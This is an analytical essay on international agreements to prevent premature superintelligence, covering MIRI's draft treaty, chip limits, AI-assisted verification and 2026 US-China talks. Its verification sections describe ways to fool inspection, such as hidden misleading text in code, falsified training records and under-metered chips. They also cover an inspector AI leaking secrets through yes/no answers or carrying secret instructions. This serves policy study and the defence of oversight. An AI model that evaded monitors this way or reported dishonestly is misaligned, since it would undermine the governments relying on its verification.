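The effect of adding more states depends on whether all of them have to succeed. If a plan needs ten states and each has a 90% chance of doing its part, it has a 35% chance of working. If any seven of the ten are enough, the chance is 99%. AI enforcement includes both kinds of task. An outsider who wants the most advanced chips needs several suppliers in different countries, so one supplier that reliably refuses may be enough to stop them. But a search for hidden projects can fail if even one government shelters such a project.

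Bensinger's point about delay is strongest when an agreement binds only careful developers. If a committee takes a year to approve a safety test, it puts a cautious developer at risk if a careless one keeps working. If the committee delays both, neither gains on the other. Bensinger welcomed ideas for slowing the whole field, but he was afraid of slowing the most careful group once it was building and using its AGI.

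He estimated that if the future is saved, there is about a 2 to 5% chance that a pivotal process will be what saves it. A critic of pivotal acts in the same discussion gave nearly the same figure for planned pivotal acts. Neither showed a calculation, so the estimates mostly reflect their different expectations about how AI will develop.

Another objection was that the owners' intentions hardly matter, because once they had an aligned AGI, they would ask it what to do, and it would persuade them either to carry out a single act or not to. Someone replied that the process might succeed earlier, by ensuring that nobody built an autonomous AGI until researchers had solved alignment. This reply is the best argument for Critch's idea, because the states would then act before anyone had an aligned AGI to consult.

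Critch's claim that a shared process is safer holds up fairly well, at least among states that agree to it. His claim that it is easier remains unproven, because a shared process removes one source of fear but requires a very large negotiation.

### A less vague proposal

Three years after Yudkowsky asked for a less vague proposal, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute published one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would be a pivotal process in Critch's sense, because many governments would each carry out part of it. It doesn't rely on an AI enforcer. Scher and his colleagues also reject the hope that early AGIs could quickly solve alignment for everyone, since those AGIs might be untrustworthy.

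The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing to stop anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

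The agreement would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored building. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the banned size of 10^24 operations, but only two weeks to reach 10^22, where monitoring begins. Between those two sizes, developers could use only methods on an approved list. A separate limit of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement.

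Under the draft, countries that refused to join could not own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and if a dangerous project continued, they could use other means to disrupt or slow it. Every member would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against non-members. A dispute process would be meant to prevent unnecessary measures.

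Yudkowsky was right that a serious version of Critch's idea would involve coercion, but less right that it would need a dictatorship, since governments already use mostly the same kinds of coercion against countries with forbidden weapons. Scher and his colleagues admit that the monitoring could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They expect the halt to last perhaps decades and acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

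### Does consent lower the capability the AI needs?

If the owners let inspectors in, the inspectors would have to do the same four tasks as an enforcer facing resistance, but their AI could be much weaker.

| Task | Against resistance | By agreement | What the AI must still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Spot hidden sites from outside or steal records | Compare the chips that owners declare with the chips that factories sold | Search for whatever is missing |
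| Attributing | Infer a project's purpose from indirect evidence | Read the project's code and logs | Recognise forbidden work and report it honestly |
| Stopping | Break into defended networks or guide an attack | Tell the owner or the government to switch the site off | Very little, until somebody refuses |
| Holding | Keep searching alone for years | Follow new chips and check limits on research | Keep finding projects as they shrink |

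Consent makes **finding** hidden chips easier. If factories have sold 20 million chips and owners declare 19 million, the AI has to look for only one million. A false lead also results only in an unnecessary visit, whereas an enforcer acting without permission might attack the wrong building. But a government that intends to cheat will give inspectors a convincing total. Scher and his colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they propose that intelligence agencies keep searching too.

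For **attributing**, the draft agreement mostly replaces judgement with measurement. Any unauthorised project that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owners say it is for. The agreement also forbids training methods that aren't on the approved list, so inspectors don't have to work out whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous. The AI can therefore be less capable, but some harmless research would have to wait for permission.

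**Stopping** a project changes most when many states enforce together. An enforcer facing a hostile government needs an AI that can beat that government's defences, but an inspector can ask a cooperating government to shut the project down. The members don't need such an AI unless one of them breaks its promise or a powerful outsider refuses to join.

The draft agreement would leave most existing chips in use, which makes a violation more dangerous. If a government with a million H100-equivalents expelled the inspectors, it could use those chips together to complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 23 days. The other members would have to notice, agree on a response and act within that time. Scher and his colleagues concede the problem, and note that if the world decommissioned its chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

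Agreement among states helps least with **holding**. Governments can jointly control the chip supply and restrict research, but the computing power needed for training can still fall. Scher and his colleagues warn that if it kept falling at the usual rate, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think doing so would be morally wrong.

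Agreement therefore greatly lowers the capability needed to deal with members, but it hardly changes the capability needed to overpower a great power that refuses. It also makes the timing condition easier to meet, partly because members that have stopped training are no longer catching up.

### The AI as inspector

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors, breaks the inspector's job into four checks:

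1. Declared models and their outputs really came from the work that the developer declared.
2. They pass whatever tests the agreement requires.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or a hidden collection of chips spread over many places.

Someone trying to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so three strong ones would not make up for a fourth that barely worked.

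To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the developer to keep its code, data and regularly saved copies of the model. They would choose some stretches of the run at random, repeat them on separate computers and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, repeating 60 random ones would catch at least one false stretch about 95% of the time. This method requires a lot of exact record-keeping but not advanced AI.

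Inspectors would then use power meters or other sensors to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. If the measurement at a site with 100,000 H100s were off by 5%, the work of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than 20 times the draft agreement's limit.

AI would be most useful for the review that Scher proposes. It could read a project's code and logs inside a small, sealed group of computers that both governments guard, answer yes or no on whether the project kept the rules, and then have its memory of the material erased. It could also look for code or data designed to fool the other checks.

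An AI inspector's yes or no is useful because governments have already agreed what to do in response. Arbital's theorem-proving oracle also gave only one bit at a time, but nobody could think of a way to use it to protect the world. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain only 125 bytes, which is far too little to smuggle out a model but enough to leak a password, so somebody would still have to control which questions the AI answered.

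Unlike an AI that attacks networks, an inspecting AI could work inside a sandbox with its safeguards on, so inspection is one of the few parts of enforcement that suit a capability-restricted AI. The inspecting AI would still have to be more honest in its reports than OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Both countries would have to trust the AI. The inspecting country would worry that the developer had found a way to trick it, perhaps with misleading text hidden in the code. The inspected country would worry that the AI had secret instructions to leak trade secrets or invent a violation. Neither would accept a model that the other had built and could secretly alter.

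One remedy would be for each government to supply its own AI, with both reading the same material. If each missed 10% of violations and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 1%. But if each wrongly accused 2% of honest projects, about 4% would be accused by at least one of them. Their mistakes might also not be independent, because developers train AIs on similar data and the same trick might fool both.

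### What works today

Baker and his co-authors describe six ways to verify an agreement, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. They based their assessment on published research and 18 expert interviews. Their July 2025 working paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

| Method | State of development in 2025 | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
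| Interviews with staff | Ready to use, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | In use for other purposes | Hard for other countries to check |
| Security features inside chips | Some versions are common | A government may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need design work or suitable existing equipment | The software to interpret the traffic is unfinished |
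| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated training runs | Could be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and both sides need computers they trust |

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and his co-authors think countries could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. AI that reads code is already sold commercially, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports no tested version that could serve as a treaty inspector for two rival governments.

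The six methods only detect cheating. Baker and his co-authors leave punishment to others, as the IAEA does when it reports suspected violations to the UN Security Council. One exception would be a chip that refuses to run unapproved work, which would enforce the rules as well as check them. Baker and his co-authors want any such enforcement to need approval from several parties, because anyone who controlled it alone could shut down another country's AI.

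*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines three goals that a treaty could adopt separately: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips aren't running a large training job, and confirming that a developer's published test results are genuine. Governments could start with the third, which is much less intrusive than searching a rival's territory.

The history of nuclear arms control is somewhat encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, AI verification need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors had managed. He wanted governments to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once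 politicians wanted to.

But technical success may not resolve the political disagreements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests came down to how many inspections to allow each year. Later that year, the two governments signed a treaty that still permitted underground tests. An AI inspector might make each visit less intrusive, but states would still have to negotiate the number of visits.

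### The diplomacy of 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except for the name of the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't limit the talks to AI smarter than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

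In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel would let either government warn the other promptly, which could prevent the sort of mistake RAND's players feared when they couldn't tell a Chinese attack from a rogue AI. But the channel gives neither government a way to check whether a warning is true.

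The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a market news site, so its report is weak evidence of what a treaty might contain.

Bessent was more specific the next day, saying both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to make sure "that AI remains under human control", according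 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even if both governments keep this promise, they could still build AI of any size.

Other American policies were at odds with joint enforcement. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but under MIRI's draft agreement they would give up that lead. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation, though most of his proposals concerned sharing AI more widely.

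American companies have also made promises under a voluntary White House accord, whose signers met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These measures might make the signers' AIs safer, but they don't apply to anyone who hasn't signed.

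The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that governments had not yet decided who would have the power to enforce any rules.

None of these arrangements, as officials and reporters have described them, limits the size of training runs, lets foreign inspectors into data centres or penalises countries that break their commitments. Governments have acted much more forcefully at home. In June, according to Biometric Update, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The government didn't need AI to enforce the order, but the company was subject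 to US law.

Public opinion might support more cooperation between states. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The poll doesn't show how many Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

Researchers are preparing for that negotiation. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation to examine how far the two countries could verify each other's AI commitments. Scher and his colleagues would also begin with confidence-building and transparency and add stronger measures in stages. The incident channel could serve as an early stage. A more useful next step would be for one government to let the other confirm one safety test on one model, which would give both some practice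 at inspection before relying on it for anything important.
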